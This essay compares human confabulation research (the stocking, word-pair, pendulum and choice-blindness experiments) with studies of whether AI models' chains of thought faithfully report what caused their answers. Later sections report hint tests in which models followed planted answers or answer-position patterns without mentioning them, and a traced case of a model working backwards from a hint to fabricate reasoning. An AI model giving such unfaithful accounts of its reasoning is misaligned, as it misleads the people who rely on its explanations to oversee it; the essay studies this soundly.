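# Confabulated human explanations and the demand for faithful AI explanations

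## What is a confabulated explanation, and what is a faithful one?

A confabulated explanation is a sincere and plausible account of one's own reasons that is not based on access to what actually caused the act or judgement. Psychologists have documented such explanations in patients with brain damage and, since the 1970s, in healthy adults. AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also explain their answers in prose when a user asks. Researchers call such an explanation faithful if it correctly reports what caused the answer. Models learn to explain themselves largely from text that people wrote and from answers that people liked, so a fault in human explanations might carry over into theirs. Several of these terms are used in more than one sense, which can cause confusion.

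### Confabulation

*Introduction* (Hirstein, 2009), the opening chapter of a collection on confabulation, traces the term to the early 1900s, when the German neurologists Bonhoeffer, Pick and Wernicke applied *Konfabulationen* to the false memories of patients with what doctors later named Korsakoff's amnesia. When asked about yesterday, such a patient describes events that never happened or that happened long ago. Over the following century, doctors extended the term to patients with no obvious memory disorder. Some of these patients deny that they are paralysed and blame arthritis for an arm that will not move. Others have had the two halves of their brain surgically disconnected. When such a patient holds a key in his left hand with his eyes shut, he may say it is a pen, because the half of the brain that speaks has no information about the key. In another case, a doctor makes a patient's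 arm move by stimulating her cortex, and she says she moved it because she felt like stretching it, although the stimulation caused the movement.

People who confabulate believe what they say, so they are not lying. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who says he has been married for four months, when he has been married for 30 years. When someone asks how he could have four children after four months, he replies that they are adopted, which is also untrue. Henry is filling a gap in his memory with something that fits the little he remembers.

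A confabulation can be true. Hirstein imagines a Korsakoff patient who names the wrong day of the week four times in a row and then says "Tuesday" on a Tuesday. The fifth answer comes from the same broken process, so Hirstein defines confabulation by its grounds rather than by whether it is false. On his definition, a person confabulates when she believes and confidently claims something ill-grounded, does not know that it is ill-grounded, and should know. The last condition fits patients whose brains no longer check their own output, but *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (2017) argues that it fits healthy people badly, because nobody has a duty to know a cause that introspection cannot reach. For healthy people, Bortolotti requires only that the person not know some key cause of her choice and make an ill-grounded claim about its causes anyway.

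She also shows how to tell a confabulation from a simple mistake. She starts with an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made famous in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, in which people choosing among identical stockings favoured the rightmost pair and attributed their choice to its qualities. Three imagined participants all say they chose their pair because it was the brightest. Sylvia did choose hers because she thought it was the brightest, so she is mistaken about the stockings but correctly reports her reason. Roberto is confabulating, because he responded to the pair's position but sincerely cites its brightness. Swati also responded to position, but she thought she was being asked for a good reason to pick a pair of stockings, so she gave one. Only evidence about what caused each choice can distinguish these three identical answers.

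### Causes and justifications

Swati's answer depends on an ambiguity in the word "why". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which count in favour of an act, from motivating reasons, which a person acts on. An earlier version of the entry adds the question of what explains the act, and illustrates it with Othello, who kills Desdemona for an infidelity that never happened. Nothing justified the killing. His motivating reason was her supposed infidelity, and a full explanation would also have to mention Iago, who planted the belief.

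A causal report describes what produced a decision, while a justification describes what would make it right. The two can also differ for AI models. For example, a model might reach a correct diagnosis by matching the patient to a similar case in its training data, then justify the diagnosis with textbook reasoning. A doctor can use that justification to check this diagnosis, but not to predict which patients the matching will fail for.

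Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and "Real" Reasons*, thinks psychologists have confused the considerations people act on with the causes that make those considerations strike them as reasons. He argues that people often name the considerations correctly and are ignorant only of the causes. Perhaps a participant chose the pair on the right because it looked brighter, without knowing that its position made it look that way. Bortolotti grants that this may sometimes happen. If it is true of most participants in such experiments, the experiments have found less confabulation than they seem to have.

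### Faithful, plausible and human-like

Much of the vocabulary for AI systems comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about programs that process language. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. Neither property guarantees the other. For example, if engineers add a second component to explain a model's decisions and train it on explanations written by people, its explanations will tend to sound convincing, but nothing in the procedure ties them to what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful account of how the model arrived at it.

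Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers' ratings of an explanation measure only its plausibility, since a reader who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that explanations help users does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights because they would trust the nicer-looking ones, even though the highlighted text played no part in any decision. A test of faithfulness has to intervene on the system. One common method deletes the words that the explanation marks as important and checks whether the decision changes. A different approach measures simulatability, which is how well a reader can predict a system's decisions on new cases from its explanation.

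Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to pass such tests in every case. An explanation leaves out most of the process it describes, so it will fail to match that process on some input. They want researchers to measure how faithful explanations are for particular tasks and kinds of input. By the same logic, one exposed confabulation does not show that a person's explanations are worthless.

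An explanation is human-like if it resembles, in form and content, what a person would give for the same decision. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2021), Jacovi and Goldberg note that people's explanations link a chain of causes to an intention, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". Some researchers treat human-likeness as part of plausibility. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju define a plausible explanation as one "coherent with human reasoning and understanding". It seems better to separate human-likeness from plausibility, because a feeble excuse is human-like but unconvincing, and an engineer may be convinced by a page of measurements that no person would offer as a reason.

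### How a model comes to explain itself

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They run a vast body of writing through it, most of it by people, and adjust its internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the word that comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including one in which somebody explains a choice. Developers then tune it. In one method, people compare the model's answers, and the tuning makes the kind they prefer more likely. In another, a program checks the answer to a maths problem or runs code the model has written, and the tuning reinforces whatever text led to a correct result. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the plausibility of model explanations to the human text and human feedback. None of these methods, in its usual form, compares an explanation with the computation behind the answer. Adding that comparison would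 be hard because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, nobody has a set of explanations known to be faithful from which a model could learn.

A self-explanation is a model's own statement, in ordinary language, of why it gave an answer. A self-explanation written after the answer is called post hoc, whether or not it accurately describes how the model reached that answer. It cannot have influenced the answer it describes. A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Each new word depends on the words already written, so this text can be part of how the model computes the answer, much as working on paper can be part of how a person does long division. Agarwal and colleagues count chain of thought as a form of self-explanation, but the two need separate names because the difference in timing is important for faithfulness. Even so, writing the reasoning first does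 not prove that it influenced the answer, since the answer may already be settled before the model writes any reasoning, in which case the chain of thought only justifies it.

### Four criteria for a faithful chain of thought

The position paper *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks faithfulness into four criteria. Its running example is a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model works out that the third side is 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm.

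- Causal relevance: each written step makes a difference to the answer. A model fails if it still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after an experimenter deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12".
- Causal dependence: the answer really comes from the written reasoning. A model fails if someone slips the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" into the question and the model answers 32 without mentioning the hint.
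- Completeness: the text discloses every critical cause. A model fails if it picks option B because the right answer in its earlier examples was always B, and writes only about the subject of the question.
- Soundness: the steps follow correct standards of reasoning. A model fails if it calculates the third side of the triangle as 16 cm and then, with no correction, adds 13.

To meet Barez and colleagues' completeness requirement, a model only has to give a simplified causal account that gets the important parts right. It doesn't have to write out every internal operation.

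The paper is inconsistent about whether a faithful explanation must be sound. It says soundness is "not a strict requirement", because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but soon afterwards calls all four criteria jointly necessary. The first statement seems right. If a model adds 5, 12 and 13 incorrectly and writes down the wrong sum it reached, its explanation is unsound but faithful. The slip from 16 to 13 is unfaithful for other reasons. The written 16 had no effect on the answer, and the text leaves out whatever produced the 13.

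Faithful and human-like are separate properties, which gives four combinations.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-like** | A model works through the triangle step by step, and altering a step alters its answer. | A model says it added 36 and 59 digit by digit, carrying the one, and leaves out the memorised shortcuts it also used. |
| **Not human-like** | A list of the internal components that produced the sum of 36 and 59, including one for "something near 36 plus something near 60". | A heat-map that marks random words of a text as the important ones. |

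The addition example comes from a real study, in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic, computed the sum and compared what they found with the model's own description. Jacovi and Goldberg invented the heat-map example.

A faithful explanation that is not human-like can be useless to its reader. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss classifiers in which one component picks words out of a review and a second component uses only those words to classify the review as favourable or unfavourable. By the usual definition, the picked words are a faithful explanation because the second component sees nothing else. But the first component could be encoding its own verdict, picking commas for favourable reviews and full stops for unfavourable ones, and a reader would learn nothing from them. In another of their hypothetical cases, the explanation is unfaithful because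 engineers train the first component to pick the words that people pick. It classifies a film review as unfavourable because of the word "Iran", but passes on the word "disappointed" because people avoid giving reasons like "Iran".

### The argument

If that happened generally, it would support a simple argument about AI explanations:

1. People often confabulate when they explain themselves.
2. AI models learn to explain from people.
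3. So models confabulate too.
4. So we should either demand less of AI explanations or stop asking for human-like ones.

There is little doubt that people sometimes confabulate, but showing that they often do takes several kinds of evidence. One is experiments with a hidden influence, a factor that the experiment shows changed a person's decision but that the person does not mention. Another is experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to report that someone has secretly swapped the thing they chose, and often give reasons for the swapped option. Researchers design both kinds of experiment to elicit these errors, so neither shows how often people confabulate in everyday life. Estimating that rate also requires tests of privileged access, meaning knowledge of one's own workings that an observer with the same outside evidence lacks. Such tests can estimate an attribute weight, a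 number for how much one feature of the options counts in a person's decisions, and compare it with the weight the person reports.

Models certainly learn the language of explanation from people. It is less clear whether they also learn to give unfaithful explanations from people, because there is another possible cause. Barez and colleagues argue that a model computes along many paths at once while a written account follows one, so its explanations would leave things out even if every human author had perfect self-knowledge. Deciding between these causes requires comparing models with more and less training on human explanations and human approval.

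A model that learns from people who confabulate may not confabulate itself, since it could use their phrases to make an accurate report. Showing that models confabulate would require repeating the human experiments on them, with the same materials where possible. Human confabulators also believe what they say, and it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to believe something. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) suggests only that model outputs may show a "structural analog" of confabulation. "Unfaithful" is the safer word for models because it implies nothing about belief.

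The two remedies need different support. Demanding less of AI explanations requires a reason to hold machines to the standard we accept from one another. Barez and colleagues reject that standard for AI, partly because we are allowed to inspect a model's internals at will but not a person's thoughts. Giving up human-like explanations makes sense only if being human-like makes them less faithful, or if something less human-like would serve readers better. To test the first condition, someone has to make explanations more human-like and measure how their faithfulness changes.

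## Do people and AI models mention what swayed them?

To show that an explanation leaves out a cause, an experimenter has to know the cause independently of the explanation. The easiest way is to change one feature of a situation, check whether decisions change with it, and then see whether people mention that feature in their reasons. Psychologists were using this method to find hidden influences by the 1930s, and AI researchers now use it on language models.

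### The stocking experiment

The best-known example, the stocking experiment, came about by accident. Nisbett and Wilson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, were trying to manipulate the smell of some clothes that shoppers would rate. That failed, but they noticed the order of the clothes made a large difference. In what they presented as a consumer survey, they then asked passers-by which item was the best quality. In one study 378 people judged four different nightgowns, and in the other 52 people judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. In both studies, people picked the rightmost item far more often than chance would predict.

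Nisbett and Wilson reported that people preferred the rightmost pair of stockings to the leftmost by "almost four to one". They published the full distribution in a paper the following year. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani quote it in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% from left to right. For 52 people, that is about 6, 9, 16 and 21 choices, or about three and a half to one for the rightmost pair over the leftmost.

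In both studies, when the interviewer asked people why they had chosen that item, nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewer then asked whether position could have affected their choice, virtually all of them said no, "usually with a worried glance at the interviewer".

### Other influences that people left out

In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words. The experimenters had chosen some pairs to bring a particular answer to mind later. For example, "ocean–moon" was supposed to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they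 liked the box.

When the experimenters asked directly, about a third of the students agreed that the word pairs had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson checked whether these students had noticed a real effect. For each target word, they estimated how many students the pair had influenced by taking the number who gave the target after seeing the pair and subtracting the number who would have given it anyway. Then they divided the number of students who reported an influence by that estimate. If students could tell, the result should be near 100% for every word, but it ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words, nobody reported the influence, and for others, many more students reported one than the pair had probably affected.

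A third study showed students a filmed interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him being rigid and distrustful. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both films, yet most of the first group found them attractive and most of the second found them irritating. The students' opinion of the man had changed how they judged these traits. Both groups denied this, and the second group said the traits had made them like him less. The experiment shows that the students denied a real influence on their judgments, but Nisbett and Wilson went a little too far in concluding that the second group had the causal relationship exactly backwards. The accent never varied, so the experiment could not test whether it also affected how much the students liked him.

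People also report influences that were not there. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students got a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving out the description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact.

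Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also say that they often predicted effects wrongly. Most of the features they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected not to matter did. Wilson and Nisbett (1978), in *The Accuracy of Verbal Reports About the Effects of Stimuli on Evaluations and Behavior*, report four experiments of this type and call people's reports "highly inaccurate".

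The closest human parallel to current tests of AI models is a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together in as many ways as they could. Most people could not find the hardest solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they got it, they said things like "It just dawned on me", and a psychology professor described a vision of monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent probing, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Before moving the cord, Maier also gave some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited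 the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped.

### The match with outsiders' guesses

Nisbett and Wilson wanted to show not only that people make mistakes about what influenced them, but also that they have no special source of information about it. To do this, they compared participants with outsiders who only read or heard a description of the experiment. The outsiders' guesses about what would influence people closely resembled the participants' reports of what had influenced them, including the mistakes.

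In the most detailed comparison, an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, participants read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five things: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it gave her a superb academic record, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether participants expected to meet her. Participants then rated her on four qualities and said how much each of the five things had affected each rating. Outsiders, who saw no file, answered questions such as how much they would like somebody if they knew she was attractive.

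The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Rating | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses | Participants' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

Participants were right about what affected their ratings of intelligence, but so were the outsiders, whose guesses correlated .98 with the actual effects. On the other three ratings, both groups did badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on shared ideas about what usually causes what. Everybody knows that good grades make a person seem intelligent, but few people know that expecting to meet somebody makes them rate her more kindly. On this view, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people has asked himself why people generally enjoy parties, then quickly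 checked for an obvious reason to reject that explanation, such as the presence of people he strongly dislikes.

From this they derived a test, which counts a correct report as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. The test is sensible, but their own data are a weak basis for applying it. There were only five things to report on, so each correlation compares five pairs of averages and has to reach about .88 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Averaging over participants also removes individual differences, where one would expect private knowledge to show up.

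Agreement on correct answers proves little, since a person could reach the truth either by looking inward or by guessing. The shared mistakes are better evidence, because participants who could observe the real causes should not make the same errors as people who never saw the file. Adair and Spinner, in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), object that the comparison is confounded and that the experiments may have prompted people to say what they thought the experimenter wanted to hear. Nisbett and Wilson had conceded part of this, writing that some people may have denied being influenced because they didn't want to look silly. That is plausible for participants who had just praised one of four identical pairs of stockings.

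### What one participant could know

The most important early reply was Smith and Miller's *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978). They reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data, found "clear evidence for subjects' access to their mental processes", and said that several of the original studies had used the wrong statistical tests. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson's definition of causality denies participants access to the information they would need.

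An experimenter finds out that word pairs affect students' answers by comparing students who saw a pair with students who did not. Each student has been in only one group, so she cannot learn by introspection what she would have said in the other. In *Self-reports on mental processes*, Nihm parodied the reasoning of psychologists who see that people "fail to identify the variable manipulated" and conclude that people do not understand their own behaviour.

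An effect on a group also doesn't show which individuals were swayed. If position had no effect, about 13 of the 52 shoppers would have chosen each pair of stockings. The actual counts were 6, 9, 16 and 21, which position could have produced by changing the choices of only 11 shoppers, about one in five, and nobody can tell which ones. The detergent example has the same problem. If 10% of students say "Tide" without a cue and 20% say it with one, then half of the cued students who said "Tide" would have said it anyway, and "my mother uses Tide" may be a good explanation of why they did.

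A commenter on the blog post *The limits of introspection* applied this to an experiment with electric shocks, which Nisbett and Wilson also discuss. The experimenters told some participants that a dummy pill would cause palpitations and trembling. These participants accepted four times as much current as the others, supposedly because they blamed the pill for their symptoms, but only 3 of the 12 said they had blamed it. The commenter suggested that perhaps only those three were affected. That is possible but seems far-fetched, because if the fourfold difference is between averages, and the other nine behaved just like the comparison group, those three must have averaged about thirteen times the normal amount.

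Three results from the 1977 case survive this objection. Nobody in the stocking study mentioned position, so the shoppers who were swayed by it must have left it out. For the same reason, the target words with a ratio of zero show that some students failed to report a real influence. Maier's experiment is stronger evidence still, because each person can be compared with himself before the cord moved. He had been stuck for minutes, then found the solution within seconds of the movement. It would be a remarkable coincidence if most people happened to think of the pendulum just then without the cue.

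Smith and Miller's objection changes what is wrong with the shopper's explanation. She has not failed to notice something in her own mind if she cannot know what she would have chosen from a different arrangement. But her explanation still leaves out a cause, and anyone who relied on it to predict her choices would get them wrong.

### Was position really the cause?

Another criticism is that the shoppers may have been right. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) lists four requirements for a fair test of whether someone is aware of an influence. The answer should not depend on irrelevant pressures, such as a wish to look sensible. The question should concern only information that bears on the decision. It should come during the decision or as soon as possible afterwards, and the person should have the same cues available when answering as when deciding.

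Newell and Shanks think the stocking study fails the second requirement, an argument they credit to Smith and Miller. People looked at the stockings one pair at a time, from left to right. Suppose a shopper's rule was to prefer the new pair if it was no worse than the last one. With four identical pairs, she ends up with the rightmost pair. She based her decisions on quality, and position only determined the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to somebody who sees a flat each day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

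As they state it, the rule cannot describe all the shoppers, because it predicts that everyone will choose the rightmost pair, and only 40% did. A looser version fits better. Suppose a shopper compares each new pair with her favourite so far and, since they are identical, judges the new one better half the time. Her chances of choosing each pair, from left to right, are then 12.5%, 12.5%, 25% and 50%. These are not far from the actual 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%, and this explanation requires no preference for pairs on the right. Like Bortolotti's Sylvia, such a shopper would know why she made her choice, even though she was wrong about the stockings.

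Nakajima and colleagues favour the explanation that Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers simply reached for whatever was handiest, in which case quality had nothing to do with their choices and their explanations were confabulated. They describe an earlier experiment by Nakajima in which students took items from shelves in a mock shop, each shelf holding four identical objects. The experimenters had put a blood-pressure cuff on one of each student's arms, supposedly for monitoring, so that students would use the other hand without thinking about it. Students using the right hand took the rightmost object 62% of the time and the leftmost 8%. Those using the left hand took the leftmost 63% of the time and the rightmost 7%. However, these students only had to pick something up, while Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were judging quality, so the cause may not be the same.

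Nobody asked the original shoppers how they had compared the stockings. Newell and Shanks say the researchers should have asked this, since only shoppers who denied comparing the pairs in sequence would have been wrong about how they chose. Their wider conclusion, that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions, is more contentious. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that poor measures of awareness weaken the evidence, but argue that Newell and Shanks understate the amount of evidence.

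*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that the stocking study did not test introspection. According to the article, introspection is directed at the process of deciding, but the researchers asked shoppers about the psychological causes of that process and then treated reasoning and looking back as introspection. This argument may well defend introspection, but it does less to defend people's explanations, because somebody who asks "why did you choose that?" often wants to know about causes and will get an answer that sounds as if it came from knowledge of them.

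### Has anyone repeated it?

In the stocking study, people favoured items on the right and denied that position had anything to do with it. Other researchers have tried to replicate the preference for the right, with mixed success, and Nakajima and colleagues list several attempts. Kruglanski and colleagues (2005) found the effect with athletic socks, but only when passers-by were in a hurry. Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues tested the claim directly in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation* and got mixed results, according to Nakajima and colleagues. In a 1995 Californian study, when a supermarket displayed identical products in three rows, shoppers took 52% from the middle row.

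In their own fieldwork, Nakajima and colleagues found a preference for the right. Diners in a university cafeteria in Japan took an average of about 66 pairs of chopsticks from the left bin, 86 from the middle and 129 from the right. The tendency was weaker in three Japanese supermarkets, where shoppers took 127, 143, 165 and 181 items from four rows of an identical product, counting from the left.

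These studies counted what people took. They lend some support to a rightward bias, although its size and even its direction vary with the setting, but they say nothing about whether people would admit to it. The evidence for the denials, which made the experiment famous, is still mainly Nisbett and Wilson's own two surveys of nightgowns and stockings from the 1970s. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, remarked that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, and that no empirical research programme was continuing it. (Their own approach was to swap people's choices in secret.)

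The word-pair, teacher and pendulum experiments don't depend on whether people favour items on the right. Together, they are good evidence that people sometimes leave out what swayed them, but weaker evidence that people have no inside information at all. Newell and Shanks cite later studies in which people predicted their own responses better than observers could, which is hard to reconcile with the second claim.

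### Hint tests on AI models

AI researchers run much the same experiment by planting something in the prompt, the text that a model receives. Barez and colleagues describe two well-known examples. In the first, from 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, early models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The prompt included sample questions whose correct answer was always in the same position. The models then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. In their chains of thought, the models argued in detail for the wrong answers and never mentioned the order of the options.

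This resembles the stocking experiment, where position also affected the choice and the explanations were entirely about the merits of the thing chosen. The models' omission is harder to excuse, because they could have cited the pattern as their reason. Somebody who notices that the answer has been B every time has a reason to guess B, whereas the position of a pair of stockings is no guide to its quality.

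Chen and colleagues (2025) planted the answer itself, with a phrase such as "the answer is C". The models usually chose the planted answer, though without the hint they would often have chosen another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues summarise this as models "almost never" admitting the hint's influence, which exaggerates these results. Still, most of the chains of thought did not mention that the model had been given the answer.

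Both models date from early 2025. Barez and colleagues still quote these rates in 2026, but the rates are a poor guide to the models now in use, which could be better or worse. The rates also don't measure how often an explanation omits a cause when nobody has planted one.

It probably means very little that the models' rates, 25% and 39%, are close to the share of Maier's participants who mentioned the moving cord, which was slightly less than a third. Maier got his figure by questioning people persistently after they had solved the problem, whereas the models' figures come from what they wrote while answering. A moving cord is also much easier to overlook than a sentence that gives the answer. Under Nisbett and Wilson's theory, people should be fairly good at reporting a hint like Chen and colleagues', because it is conspicuous and everybody knows that being told an answer can affect their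 own. A fair comparison would give people the same questions with the same planted answers and ask them to write out their reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava, whom Barez and colleagues cite, caution that hint tests can overstate how unfaithful models are. One way this could happen is that a test treats an incomplete explanation as a false one. Barez and colleagues allow that a chain of thought can be incomplete and still informative, if the steps it does contain affect the answer. For example, a model might use the hint to decide which approach to try, and then reach the answer by the approach it describes. Its explanation leaves out something important, but the steps it describes are real. A test that only looks for a mention of the hint would put that explanation in the same category as reasoning the model made up to fit the answer.

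Models also often answer the same question differently, because software picks each word partly at random. Some answers that change when the hint appears would have changed anyway. Suppose a model switches to the planted answer on 40 questions and mentions the hint in 10 of them, or 25%. If running the same questions again without a hint produces 10 such switches by chance, the hint caused only about 30 of the 40. If all 10 mentions belong to those 30, the true rate is about 33%. Nisbett and Wilson made the same correction in the word-pair study when they subtracted the students who would have said "Tide" without a cue.

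The problem remains despite both points, because the model in this example still leaves out the hint in two thirds of the cases where the hint affected its answer.

### What rerunning a model adds

An experimenter can give a model the same question with and without the hint as many times as she likes, and earlier attempts won't affect its answers unless she includes them in the prompt. She can't do this with a shopper, who would remember the stockings when shown the pairs again in a different order. Repeating the question solves most of the problem of inferring individual cases from groups. Instead of working out that about 11 out of 52 deciders must have been swayed, she can find the particular questions on which the hint changes this model's answers.

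Because a model's answers vary randomly between runs, we can't always tell whether a hint changed the answer in a particular run. Suppose a model picks C in 20% of runs without a hint and in 90% with one. The hint clearly affects how the model answers that question, but some of the runs that ended in C with the hint would have done so without it, and nobody can tell which. There is no such doubt when the model never picks C without the hint and always picks it with the hint.

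Rerunning also helps with Newell and Shanks's complaint about indirect causes. The hint may only influence the reasoning the model writes, which then leads to the answer, just as position may only have influenced the order in which shoppers looked. An experimenter can check by deleting the hint, keeping the reasoning, and seeing whether the answer changes. Sometimes researchers can also look inside the model. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote out several steps ending in 4. By tracing its internal computation, the researchers found that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. So the model wrote its reasoning to fit an answer it already had, rather than reaching the answer through the reasoning.

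Hint tests do well on another of Newell and Shanks's requirements, timing, because the model writes its chain of thought before it answers. They do worse on how directly they ask about the influence. Nisbett and Wilson's interviewers asked shoppers outright whether position had affected them, and the shoppers said no. In the tests that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers make a more general request and check whether the model's reasoning or justifications mention the hint. If the model doesn't mention it, researchers learn less than they would from a denial.

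Part of Smith and Miller's objection applies to models as much as to people. The experimenter can compare runs with and without the hint, but in any single run the model has only one version of the prompt. It can report that the prompt contains the words "the answer is C", but to tell whether those words changed its answer, it would need to know what it would have answered without them, and it has no record of that. So when a chain of thought omits a hint that changed the answer, the omission is good evidence that the explanation is incomplete, but it is not by itself a sign that the model knew about the influence and hid it.

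## Will people and AI models defend a choice they never made?

In the stocking experiment, nobody could tell which shoppers the position had swayed, so nobody could show that any particular shopper's explanation was false. A group based mainly at Lund University in Sweden avoided this problem in their experiments on choice blindness. If somebody unknowingly receives the option she rejected and praises a feature that only that option has, the feature cannot be why she made her choice. The researchers could directly observe only that most people did not report the swap, although the name "choice blindness" suggests that people did not notice it.

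### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After six of the choices, the experimenter asked for reasons. For three of those six, he had swapped the photographs with a conjuring trick:

1. He holds up two photographs, with a copy of the opposite face hidden behind each.
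2. The participant points to the face she prefers.
3. He lays the photographs face down and slides the hidden card across the table to her, covering the one she chose with his sleeve.
4. She picks up the card, about two seconds after the faces went down, and he immediately asks why she chose it.

After excluding two people who saw through a badly performed trick, the researchers had 118 participants and 354 swaps. Participants reported only 46 of the swaps (13%) at the time. In interviews afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly direct questions and let anyone who claimed to have noticed something look through the photographs for swapped ones. Even counting these later identifications, participants caught at most 26% of the swaps. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, others had five, and others had as long as they liked. Unlimited time helped, but people who had it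 still reported no more than 27% of swaps at the time, even when choosing between the less similar faces.

The interviewer also asked the participants who had noticed nothing whether they would notice if somebody swapped the faces in a similar experiment, and 84% said they would.

Some of the reasons people gave fitted only the face in their hand. For example, somebody who had chosen a blonde woman said he had picked the woman in the picture for her dark hair. Other reasons fitted only the original face, such as when somebody holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had liked her smile. Others, such as "she has a nice face", could describe either woman. Only reasons of the first type are certainly confabulated. People who mentioned the absent smile were telling the truth about their choice, without realising that they were holding the wrong picture. The 87% of swaps that people did not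 point out therefore doesn't measure how often they confabulated.

### Are ordinary reasons made up too?

Independent raters found the reasons for swapped choices just as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons for real ones. In 2006, Johansson and colleagues looked for subtler differences in the reasons given by 80 new participants in a similar experiment. They compared 228 reports about real choices with 163 about undetected swaps on more than 30 measures, including hedges such as "I suppose", pauses, laughter, pronouns and verb tenses. They also used a program that compares the meanings of texts based on which words tend to occur together.

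The word counts showed only two differences, both among people the experimenter encouraged to talk for up to a minute. These people used slightly more nouns (8.9% of words against 7.8%) and positive adjectives (4.7% against 3.7%) when explaining real choices than when explaining choices they had not made. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 reports, and with so many comparisons, chance alone should produce about two. The same measures showed more than twenty differences between men's and women's reports, so they were sensitive enough to detect some differences.

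The word counts support no more than a hypothesis that people also make up the reasons for their ordinary choices, because different processes can produce similar words. Lying and telling the truth are very different processes, but Johansson and colleagues note that untrained people can't tell lies from true statements by their wording, and specialised software gets only about 60–65% right. In 2005, they suggested that confabulation might be the norm and truthful reporting "something that needs to be argued for". In 2006, they called this a hypothesis for further experiments.

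The averages could also hide some accurate reports. People noticed about a quarter of the swaps in this experiment, presumably the ones where they best remembered their choice, and the analysis excluded those trials. They probably remembered a similar share of their unswapped choices just as well, but there is no way to tell which reports were about those choices, so the analysis included them with the rest.

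Suppose, though, that people do construct ordinary reasons on the spot, by looking at the photograph in their hand and asking themselves what they like about it. After a swap, this method fails because they are looking at the wrong face. After a real choice, it may well give the right answer, because the features that appeal to somebody now are probably the ones that appealed to her a few seconds ago. Her reason would be post hoc but could still be faithful. The analysis does show that a listener can't tell reasons for real choices from reasons for swapped ones, so an explanation's detail and confidence are little evidence that it is faithful.

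### Noticing without saying so

In a commentary on the 2006 paper, Moore and Haggard suggested that some participants suspect a mismatch but don't want to admit it to the experimenter. Johansson and colleagues replied that they had now tested nearly 500 people, and that many were "utterly surprised" to learn about the swaps.

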